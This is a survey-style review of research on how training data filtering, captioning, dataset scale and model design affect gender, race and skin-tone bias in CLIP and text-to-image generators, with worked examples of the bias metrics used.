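*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the CLIP filter by comparing two English datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs, one sampled at random and the other selected by CLIP. With equal training, the model given CLIP-filtered data had a slightly lower average error on Western tests (22.1% against 23.2%) but a clearly higher one on tests of cultural diversity (55.0% against 49.5%), so the Western tests alone would suggest that the filter had helped.

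The CLIP filter did help with gender bias. Wang and colleagues had each model label random pictures "male" or "female". The answers were 31 points from an even split with the random sample and 14 points with the filtered one. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that the same kind of filter removed more women. Captions that mention women pass the filter easily, and they may matter more for this test than the number of women in the pictures. The score also varied between 11 and 27 points during training, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

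### Choosing attractive pictures

Developers of image generators also want pictures that look good. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small network that turns a picture's CLIP vector into a score from 1 to 10, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) still uses an aesthetic score to filter its dataset, and this step removed more pictures than any other except the size filter.

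*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) compared about 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Captions mentioning women were over-represented in the top group, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. The top group had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay" and nine with "transgender".

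Taylor and colleagues also scored pictures of 249,351 works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5. Sixty of these were Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. They see an "imperial gaze" in this, but Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score, and only one of 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art scored that high. A preference for flat, realistic pictures explains much of the pattern. That preference still works against any culture whose art, at least in this museum, consists mainly of objects rather than pictures.

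The ratings behind the predictor came from a narrow group. About 60% of the rated pictures were from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87.4% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining pictures. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the mix by what he called his "subjective taste".

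*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether such scorers respond to skin tone itself, by altering it by degrees within the same picture while keeping lighting and composition fixed. It attributes the changes in score to image fidelity rather than skin tone, and argues that comparisons between different pictures misjudge both the size and the direction of the bias. This weakens the case that the scorers are biased by skin tone, but the findings about which pictures pass the filter still stand, because a scorer unaffected by skin tone will still discard more of a group's pictures if more of them are blurred or badly lit.

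### Removing sexual and violent pictures

The aesthetic score favoured captions about women. OpenAI's safety filters for DALL·E 2 had the opposite effect, according to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent pictures and set them to catch as many as possible, even if they also flagged many acceptable ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

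OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have dropped from 50% to 48% of their combined total. That change is small compared with the one in the CEO pictures, although OpenAI gives no counts for those. The filters may have removed women from some settings far more than from others, or the model may have amplified a slight shift. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two explanations.

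OpenAI kept the filters and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are now a third of the data, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. Real pictures have no such convenient labels, so OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to guess which one a picture x came from. The weight of the picture was

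w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI trained the classifier on equal numbers of pictures from each dataset, so this ratio estimates how much more common such pictures are in the unfiltered data. Weighting the filtered pictures by it brings them back towards the original distribution. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories of pictures rather than the filter's exact rule.

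After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values. But reweighting can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely, and it aims only to match the unfiltered data, in which CEOs were already mostly men.

### Captions from a model

Pictures that pass the filters may still get new captions. *RICO* (2025) credits DALL·E 3 with popularising the practice of replacing poor alt text with a model's description. The practice spread because it improves the models trained on these captions. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025), training on 100 million such captions produced better vision-language models than training on the original alt text. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for an image generator, uses several captions per picture, all from a vision-language model.

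Millions of people write alt text, and their habits differ, but a captioning model applies the same tendencies to every picture. If it tends to describe women in white coats as nurses, it removes the word "doctor" from the captions of female doctors throughout the dataset. It can also remove names. A model that doesn't recognise the Milad Tower may replace the alt text "Milad Tower, Tehran" with "a tall tower at dusk", and a generator trained on that caption can't connect the picture with Iran.

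The evidence on whether captioning adds bias is mixed. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) scored 12 captioning models for racial bias amplification. Nine had positive scores, meaning amplification, but LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence had negative scores. These three are among the more recent models in the test and are closer to what developers now use for captioning. Girrbach and colleagues found that generated captions for LAION-400M were more positive in tone than the alt text, and attributed this to the captions' greater length.

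Using CLIP to choose the best of several captions could reintroduce bias. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a CLIP-based quality score sometimes rewarded inappropriate gendered wording. *TextTeacher* (2026) warns that a captioning model can also pass bias from its own training data through its captions into another model, where an audit may not find it.

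### Generated pictures in the next dataset

Future web crawls will contain many AI-generated pictures. Nizam and Davis mention a common worry that models trained on these pictures will reinforce existing imbalances over time. Whether the effect compounds depends partly on the supply of real pictures. Suppose women make up 40% of the people in real pictures, and every generator shows 10 points fewer women than its training data. If each new dataset is 80% new real pictures and 20% output from the previous model, the share of women falls to 38%, then 37.6%, and settles at 37.5%. If the 80% comes instead from the previous dataset, which already mixes real and generated pictures, the share falls by two points every round.

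This assumes that the generator always exaggerates in the same direction. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested what happens in practice. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the CC3M dataset and used Stable Diffusion to make a new picture from each caption. They then trained versions of CLIP with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the real pictures replaced by generated ones, training each version three times.

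Bias did not rise consistently as the share of generated pictures grew. When the model had to find the right picture for a caption, the performance gap between age groups widened. On one dataset, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. Chen and colleagues also trained two captioning models on similar mixtures. One model's skin-tone bias score rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while the other's was 2.2 at both the lowest and highest shares of generated pictures.

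They suggest two reasons. The real pictures were already very skewed, with 3,166 lighter-skinned and 318 darker-skinned people in CC3M's validation set, so the generated ones may have added little to the skew. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which left less for a model to learn about gender or age. Newer generators draw faces better, so any protection the blurring gave is probably temporary.

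The experiment was also a mild test, with a dataset about 130 times smaller than the original CLIP's and only one round of training on generated pictures. The prompts given to Stable Diffusion were captions of real pictures, so they specified a woman whenever the caption mentioned one. People who type "a doctor" don't specify a gender. Chen and colleagues cite a study led by Rohan Taori in which feeding a model's output into later rounds of training could worsen bias.

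*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) did cover several rounds of training with generated data, using image classifiers trained on coloured digits and everyday objects. There too, how the bias changed depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator. These were not social biases, so the result is little evidence about bias involving people.

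A skew can also build up without any retraining. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a loop in which one model generates a picture of a person showing an emotion, another describes it, and the description becomes the next prompt. In a small run of five rounds per emotion, the people pictured were mostly young, light-skinned and female, and larger runs that started from photographs shifted in the same direction. DALL·E 2's filters, by contrast, had reduced the number of women, so repeatedly reusing generated material does not necessarily strengthen a dataset's original skew.

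## How much of a model's bias comes from its data, and how much does the model add?

An image generator that shows few women as engineers may be reproducing an imbalance in its training images or exaggerating it. To find out which, researchers have to count the same thing in the training data and in the output. They can then check whether the words associated with men in the data are also associated with men in the output, and whether the skew is larger in the output. These two checks are separate because a model can associate the same words with men as its data does and still exaggerate the skew.

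### Predicting a model's associations from its captions

Earlier studies mostly compared models with stand-ins for the training data, such as US labour statistics. Girrbach and colleagues had gender labels for nearly all of LAION-400M, so they could compare models with the data itself. They took words for social categories from two lists. One came from a study of online image search and contains roles and occupations such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The other, So-B-IT, comes from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and groups words by the kind of stereotype they can carry, including crime, appearance and religion. They dropped words that appear fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 categories from the first list and 356 from the second.

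To measure dataset bias, they found every caption containing each category's word, kept those whose picture showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage of these pictures that showed women. If 2,000 such pictures went with "sailor" and 300 showed women, the figure would be 15%.

CLIP produces vectors rather than pictures, so its bias needs a different measure. For a category c, the researchers used

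d(c) = [ mean_{x∈F} cos(x, c) − mean_{y∈M} cos(y, c) ] / stddev_{w∈F∪M} cos(w, c)

F is a set of pictures of women and M is a set of pictures of men. The cosine similarity, cos(x, c), measures how closely the vectors of picture x and word c align in direction. Suppose the average similarity to "sailor" is 0.21 for the women's pictures and 0.23 for the men's, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over all the pictures. Then d is −1, so the men's pictures are on average one standard deviation closer to the word. Dividing by the standard deviation makes d comparable across words whose similarities vary by different amounts.

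*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) found that these associations carry over into image search, where a model ranks pictures by how well they fit a text query.

Dataset bias predicted CLIP's bias well. A linear fit across the categories of the first list had an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.71 when the pictures in F and M came from LAION-400M, and of 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. Twelve CLIP models showed the same pattern. The fit was weaker for So-B-IT, probably because it has many adjectives. "Tall", for instance, often describes a building in a picture that happens to include a person.

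For image generators, the researchers could count women directly. They collected 100 pictures for each of 3,710 categories from each of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, 742,000 in all, using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They counted only pictures with exactly one person whose gender a vision-language model could label, and generated up to 500 per category to get 100 of these. The fit with LAION-400M had an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for their training data, and the fit with the real data might be closer.

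The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the category words appeared with people who were not White. Hamidieh and colleagues provide some evidence on individual words by having CLIP models search a set of face photographs, balanced by race and gender, for words from their list. "Terrorist" brought up mostly Middle Eastern men, and "homemaker" brought up Indian women far more often than other women. The researchers then looked up some such words in a dataset used to train CLIP models and found the same stereotypes there. They chose these words because the models were biased on them, so the match is weak evidence of how reliably racial bias passes from data to model in general.

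### Why a close fit does not rule out amplification

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result by saying that 60% to 70% of the gender bias in these models is linearly predictable from the data. It would be easy to conclude that the data is responsible for 60% to 70% of the bias and the model for the rest, but R² does not measure that. Its formula is

R² = 1 − Σ_c (y_c − ŷ_c)² / Σ_c (y_c − ȳ)²

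where y_c is the model's bias for category c, ŷ_c is the value the line predicts, and ȳ is the average over all categories. R² therefore describes how well the data predicts the *differences* between categories. It does not depend on how steep the line is.

The table shows five invented occupations in which the model doubles every skew.

| Occupation | Women in the data | Women in the output |
|---|---|---|
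| Plumber | 30% | 10% |
| Chemist | 40% | 30% |
| Journalist | 45% | 40% |
| Teacher | 60% | 70% |
| Florist | 70% | 90% |

The share of women goes from 20 points below an equal split to 40 below for plumbers, and from 20 points above to 40 above for florists. All five occupations lie on the line "output = 2 × data − 50", so R² is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the model showed ten points fewer women in every occupation. A model that missed each figure by a few points at random, with no amplification on average, would have a lower R².

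The slope could reveal amplification in the Stable Diffusion results, because the bias in the data and in the output are both measured as percentages of women. It can't for CLIP, because the score d(c) is measured in standard deviations, and no particular number of standard deviations corresponds to 15% women in the data.

Part of the unexplained 30% to 40% is noise rather than bias added by the model, since a percentage based on 100 pictures has a standard error of up to five points. Another part may come from the data in ways that a simple count misses. If "coach" often appears in captions with "boxing", and pictures of boxing mostly show men, a model may associate "coach" with men more strongly than the pictures of coaches alone would suggest. Girrbach and colleagues identified such indirect links as the most promising thing to study next but did not measure them. They also tried fitting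 curves instead of straight lines, which raised R² by only one to three points.

The fit also does not prove that the data caused the bias. Web pictures from the same years reflect the same societies, so a model trained on one crawl will tend to resemble another. Stable Diffusion's results, for example, fit LAION-400M about as closely as CLIP's do. Changing the data and retraining gives better evidence of cause. When OpenAI did this with GLIDE, the version trained on filtered data showed even fewer women as CEOs.

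### The missing engineers

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification directly, with a formula from earlier work on image recognition:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The formula compares how far each is from an equal split. For "engineer", women were 25% of the people in the training pictures and about 10% in Stable Diffusion's output, so the amplification, A, is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points. For the five invented occupations above, A is 20, 10, 5, 10 and 20, or 13 on average. A negative value means the output is closer to an equal split than the training data.

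The formula fails when a skew changes direction. If women were 40% of the people in the data and 60% in the output, A would be zero, even though women had gone from the minority to the majority. The researchers left out occupations where the skew changed direction.

They studied 62 occupations, some mostly male in the data (CEO), some fairly even (journalist) and some mostly female (dietitian). For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work". To get T, they searched the English captions of LAION-5B for the occupation's name and randomly picked 500 matching pictures. CLIP labelled the gender in both sets, and they kept only pictures with a single face and a label that CLIP rated at least 90% likely. Average amplification was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

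That is odd, because training rewards a model for imitating its data. Seshadri and colleagues found much of the explanation in the captions. None of their prompts mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did, and caption writers did so more often for the less common gender. Of the pictures of female mechanics, 68% had a caption with a gender word or another explicit indication, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among the engineers, women made up about 40% of those whose captions indicated gender and about 10% of the rest. With 1,000 pictures and the published percentages, the numbers would look like this:

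| Training captions for "engineer" | Pictures | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicate gender | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Do not indicate gender | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

A prompt that mentions only "an engineer" resembles the captions in the second row. If T is 10 instead of 25, amplification is 40 − 40 = 0. The model had learned what images of an "engineer" usually show when the caption doesn't specify a gender, and it reproduced that pattern.

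On this account, the skew still comes from the data, but from the wording of the captions as well as the number of women pictured, which affects how a developer should correct it. Suppose a developer adds 500 pictures of women to the 1,000 in the table, all captioned "female engineer". Women now make up 750 of the 1,500 pictures, or half. The captions without gender words have not changed, though, so a model that works as described would still show about 10% women for "an engineer", and the formula applied to all the captions would give 40 points of amplification. If the developer instead deleted the gender words from the original 1,000 captions, the plain word "engineer" would be paired with women in 25% of the pictures, with no new pictures needed. The model might then get worse at following a request for a female engineer. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to read more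 like the prompts people use.

### Comparing like with like

Captions and prompts differ in more than their gender words. The researchers searched the captions for "president" and found ones about the presidents of a business association, a cricket board and a basketball team. When given the prompt "A photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion drew heads of state, often American ones. The two sets of pictures showed different jobs, so comparing the share of women in them could not show how much bias the model had added.

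To correct for this, they used a network that turns sentences into vectors to pick the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, and the captions for "president" now mostly referred to national leaders. The table shows average amplification, in percentage points, for each way of choosing captions.

| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
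|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only captions similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

With both corrections, about two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears. (The figure of 4.35 may be a slip, since the results for the four separate prompts average 4.24.)

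The researchers also used the training captions themselves as prompts, generating ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of that drop is automatic, because a caption containing "female mechanic" already specifies the gender, and the model followed such cues in 98.4% of cases. Captions without gender words give a fairer figure of 2.05 points. Both figures are small, but the differences from zero are statistically significant.

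The corrections have weaknesses. If the network that measures similarity links "engineer" with men, it will favour captions about male engineers, and the gap will shrink because of that bias. The researchers detected gender in captions partly from first names, using a software library that covers European names much better than others. Some captions in the group "without gender words" may therefore contain gendered names that the library missed.

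### What is left over

The amplification that remains depends heavily on the prompt. With both corrections, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone. The researchers could rule out a true figure of zero for the portrait prompt and the one at work, but not for the face prompt or the one with a smiling person. Phrases have their own associations, apart from the occupation. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly women, so a study's conclusion about attorneys could depend on which prompt it used.

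Another possible source is the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the one from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on unpublished data. If that encoder associates "engineer" with men, the skew still comes from data, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the examples. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's effect from that of the image network. They also sampled captions from all the English data, but Stability AI trained these versions further on pictures with high aesthetic scores, which show a different mix of people. Roos and colleagues found that the sampler's settings also affect the bias.

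Someone who types "an engineer" gets a woman in about one picture in ten, whether the right comparison is the 25% for all captions or the 10% for captions without gender words. Hardly any users copy their prompts from LAION. The result mainly matters to developers, who might otherwise work on the training procedure when the captions need attention. Seshadri and colleagues also note that the output can be undesirable even when it faithfully copies a skewed dataset.

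### Do the results hold for newer generators?

All of these generators are early models. The transfer experiment by Girrbach and colleagues is more recent than the amplification study, but it used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 because they were trained on LAION's public data. Outsiders can't calculate T for the leading commercial models, whose training data is not public.

Captions have also changed, because many developers now use a vision-language model to rewrite them. The rewritten captions no longer mention gender mainly when it is unusual. If nearly every caption contains "a man" or "a woman", what a generator draws for "an engineer" will depend on the few captions that leave gender out, which may be untypical. If the captions use "a person" instead, "engineer" will be paired with whatever mix of genders the pictures show. The fall from 12.57 to 4.35 points therefore can't be used as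 an estimate for a current model, but the mismatch between captions and prompts is still a reason to distrust simple comparisons.

Smith and colleagues still make this kind of comparison in their 2026 survey. They define amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data and use the engineer figures, 25% and 10%, as their example. The example fits their definition, but the study they cite used the same engineers to show how the gap can disappear.

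### Does more data help?

If a model mostly copies its data, training it on a larger dataset with the same mix of pictures and captions should barely change its bias. But larger crawls rarely have the same mix. LAION-5B used a looser filter for matching images to captions than LAION-400M did, and Birhane and colleagues found a higher rate of hateful captions in LAION-5B in their 2023 audit.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They used photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender, all with neutral expressions and wearing the same grey T-shirt. Each model assigned every photograph one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table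 shows how often the models labelled men "criminal" before and after the increase in data. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L/14 has 428 million.

| Men labelled "criminal" | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
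| Asian | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

More data lowered the figures for the smaller models but raised them steeply for the large one. ViT-B/32 labeled nearly every man a criminal when trained on less data, and with more data it still gave that label to slightly more Black men than ViT-L/14 did.

In the large model, "criminal" mostly replaced "suspicious person" as a label for Black and White men, so the total share of crime-related labels for these men hardly changed. "Criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men and 54 for White men, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and 52. The results did get worse for women, who receive little attention in the paper's summary. "Human being" fell by 56 points for White women and 41 for Latina women, and crime-related labels took its place. A similar swap makes ViT-B/32 look better than it is. For Black women, "criminal" fell by 69 points, but "suspicious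 person" rose by 62.

Birhane and colleagues warn that a different set of labels, or even a synonym for "human being", could reverse such results. The models also differed in batch size and length of training, as well as in the amount of data. Still, training on five times as much web data did not remove the association between Black men and crime at any model size.

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) ran a similar comparison with more tests. Their measure, Max Skew, divides the higher of two groups' rates by the lower one and subtracts 1. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals, the skew is 12/8 − 1 = 0.5. For race, they averaged this over all pairs of groups. They tested the models on FairFace, a set of pictures that show only faces, and PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices. The table gives the skew in crime-related labels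 for models trained on LAION-400M and for models trained on LAION-2B.

| Model | Pictures | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | FairFace | 0.45 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.30 |
| ViT-B/32 | PATA | 1.86 → 1.98 | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| ViT-L/14 | FairFace | 2.18 → 2.65 | 2.76 → 4.02 |
| ViT-L/14 | PATA | 3.10 → 1.24 | 2.18 → 4.64 |

Six of the eight figures went up. The researchers also tested adjectives for warmth and for competence. Over all the tests, 14 of 24 comparisons got worse with more data and 10 got better, which is close to what chance would produce and doesn't support the researchers' claim that every measure got worse. The evidence that more LAION data increases bias is fairly good for race and crime, and weak for the rest.

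Max Skew is also a ratio, so it can become very large when a label is rare. The large model trained on LAION-2B gave crime-related labels to only 3% of the FairFace pictures and had a gender skew of 2.65. OpenAI's large CLIP gave them to 13% and had a gender skew of 0.23. OpenAI's model therefore wrongly labelled about four times as many people, although it treated the genders more equally.

Some associations seem to appear only when a model is trained on a great deal of data. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines whether 43 CLIP models reproduce the snap judgements people make from faces. Only models trained on the largest dataset reproduced human-like impressions of traits that can't be seen in a face, such as trustworthiness. The more widely people shared a bias, the more strongly it appeared in the models, as one would expect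 if the models learn it from the data.

### Does a larger model help?

The effect of model size depends on the data. Al Sahili and colleagues found that moving from ViT-B/32 to the larger ViT-L/14 raised the skew in crime-related labels in seven of eight comparisons for models trained on LAION. For OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data is unpublished, the larger size cut the gender skew from 1.19 to 0.23 on FairFace and from 1.09 to 0.20 on PATA. Their race skew rose from 1.81 to 5.28 on FairFace but fell from 3.59 to 1.54 on PATA, so the choice of test images can also reverse the effect of size.

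Changing the source of the data made a large difference with model size and amount of data held constant. Models trained on LAION-400M mostly had more gender skew in crime-related labels than OpenAI's and less race skew, in three of four comparisons each. (The paper's abstract has this the other way round.)

A handful of models is too few to settle the question, but two larger surveys give clearer results. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Their score has the same form as d(c) above, but measures whether a model places one group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each design choice with the others held constant. The choice of dataset significantly predicted the score, but the number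 of parameters, the architecture and the size of the dataset did not.

The models with the lowest bias scores included those trained on CC12M, whose creators replaced people's names in the captions with a generic word for a person. The models with the highest scores were trained on the DFN datasets, for which a neural network selects the image–text pairs that lead to the most accurate models. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance makes social bias worse. However, their regression also includes tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. More accurate models had much stronger associations of this kind, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82, but these associations are not socially harmful. For race, the correlation with accuracy was significant only when the test used images for both the groups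 and the pleasant or unpleasant things, and it was 0.35. The DFN models' high scores may therefore reflect harmless associations as much as social bias.

The second survey reached nearly the opposite conclusion about filtered data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, measuring how well each model does on the group where it performs worst. One test is to tell blond from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare and models often misclassify them. The other is to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object may both be misleading, as with a pickup truck next to a traffic light on a city street.

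Larger models were better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. For the worst group, the correlation was 0.48 on the hair test and 0.05 on the car test. Among models that differed only in size, a step up in size improved ordinary accuracy in 25 of 26 cases, by 2.6 points on average. On the hardest group, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points for hair and 4.2 points for cars. The larger models gained most on pictures where the background and the object matched the car, which suggests that they were better at using context, including misleading context.

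The amount of training data still correlated with worst-group accuracy, at 0.57 on the hair test and 0.41 on the car test. Filtering appeared to help as well. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a relative of the DFN datasets, reached 78.7% on the hardest group of cars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered crawl of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but these two scores are close to the extremes. DFN-2B, which is also filtered, scored 62.8%, and the much less strictly filtered LAION-2B scored 62.2%.

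The two surveys' results on the DFN datasets differ largely because the surveys measure different things. A model can recognise a blond man's hair correctly and still place Black faces closer to unpleasant words, and data that improves the recognition need not reduce the association. Sarridis and colleagues' results are about misleading cues in general, so they are not direct evidence about stereotypes. Both surveys found that adding parameters does not reliably reduce bias.

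## Which steps of image generation strengthen or weaken a bias?

Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining amplification in Stable Diffusion came from the text encoder or the image network. Other experiments help narrow this down by keeping the trained model fixed and changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the guidance scale or the number of steps.

### Attributes the prompt never mentioned

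The text encoder's vectors can carry more information than the user wrote, and making the same request in several languages is one way to show this. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) wrote English prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives and translated them into eight other languages, with native speakers checking the results. Including variants, they had 3,630 prompts, and they generated 100 pictures for each from five multilingual generators. In one example, the same model with the same starting noise produced almost identical pictures for the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor", except that the people differed in apparent gender.

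A classifier labelled the gender of each face, and the researchers averaged the distance from an even split over all prompts:

MAD = (1/|X|) · Σ_x |P(x) − 0.5|

X is the set of prompts, and P(x) is the share of pictures for prompt x that show one of the two genders. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 0.5 means each prompt produced only one gender. If a coin toss decided the gender in each picture, the score would be about 0.04, because 100 pictures rarely split exactly evenly.

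All five generators showed substantial bias, and the amount depended on the language of the prompt. Grammatical gender did not explain the differences. MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. Prompts in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, also produced biased images. Since the image network is the same for every language, the differences must come from the vectors that represent the prompt.

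In languages that a generator had not learned, the score was close to what a coin toss would give, but only because the pictures were almost random and often had little to do with the prompt. The score also doesn't show the direction of a bias, so it would stay the same if switching languages turned mostly male accountants into mostly female ones. Although the paper's title has the word "magnifies", the score compares the pictures with an even split, not with the training data, so it doesn't measure whether the generator amplified a bias in that data.

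Rewording the prompts with descriptions such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" lowered the average bias but did not remove it, and the pictures matched the job less closely. German writers sometimes use an asterisk to include all genders, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer. Using this form often changed the person pictured from a man to a woman, but rarely from a woman to a man. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to how the encoder splits words. It splits "Jurist\*in" into the masculine stem, the asterisk and the feminine ending, and "Juristin", a female lawyer, into the same stem and ending. The asterisk seems to have little effect, so the encoder treats the neutral form much like the feminine one. When the prompt used the feminine form, nearly all the pictures showed women, so the generators can draw women in these jobs.

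Many newer generators use a large language model as their text encoder. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that these generators follow prompts better than those without one but also show much more demographic skew, with Qwen-Image the most biased. The two groups also differ in training data, so this comparison cannot show that the encoder causes the skew. A second, more informative test removed the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that the language model receives with each request. This weakened the gender associations in the text vectors, even though the user's words stayed the same.

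The bias in a language model's writing is a poor predictor of the bias in pictures from related image generators. Park and colleagues compared stories by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with photos and storyboards from image generators in the same two families. The stories were biased about as often as the photos and neutral about as often as the storyboards, so neither image format matched the stories on both rates.

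### Family income and skin tone

The added attribute can also be skin tone. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) asked three commercial generators for an ID-card portrait of a worker in each of 210 occupations, once "from a high income family" and once from a low income one. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, then rated the faces on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The table counts ratings of 1 to 5 as light.

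| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

Each occupation appeared with both incomes, so the mix of jobs can't explain the gap. Half of the prompts also asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. The gap was somewhat smaller for these prompts, but that difference could be due to chance. Most faces were light even with low-income prompts.

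GPT-5 mini's skin-tone ratings are a possible weakness. On photographs of real people, the model was off by 0.93 steps on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 volunteers. Errors of that size would create a gap only if they went in different directions for the two incomes, which could happen if clothing influenced the ratings. Maurya and colleagues did not test the model's ratings on generated faces. Because the generators are closed products, the experiment also can't show whether the text encoder, hidden prompt rewriting or the image network links income to skin tone.

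### How guidance works

The usual way to steer a picture towards the prompt is classifier-free guidance. During training, developers leave out the caption for some of the pictures, so the network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation, the sampler makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε(x, prompt) + w · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, empty)]

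Here x is the noisy picture, ε is the network's estimate of its noise, and w is the guidance scale. Roos and colleagues use this convention, in which w = 0 means no extra guidance. Many programs and papers report 1 + w instead, so a common Stable Diffusion setting of 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5. All figures below use w.

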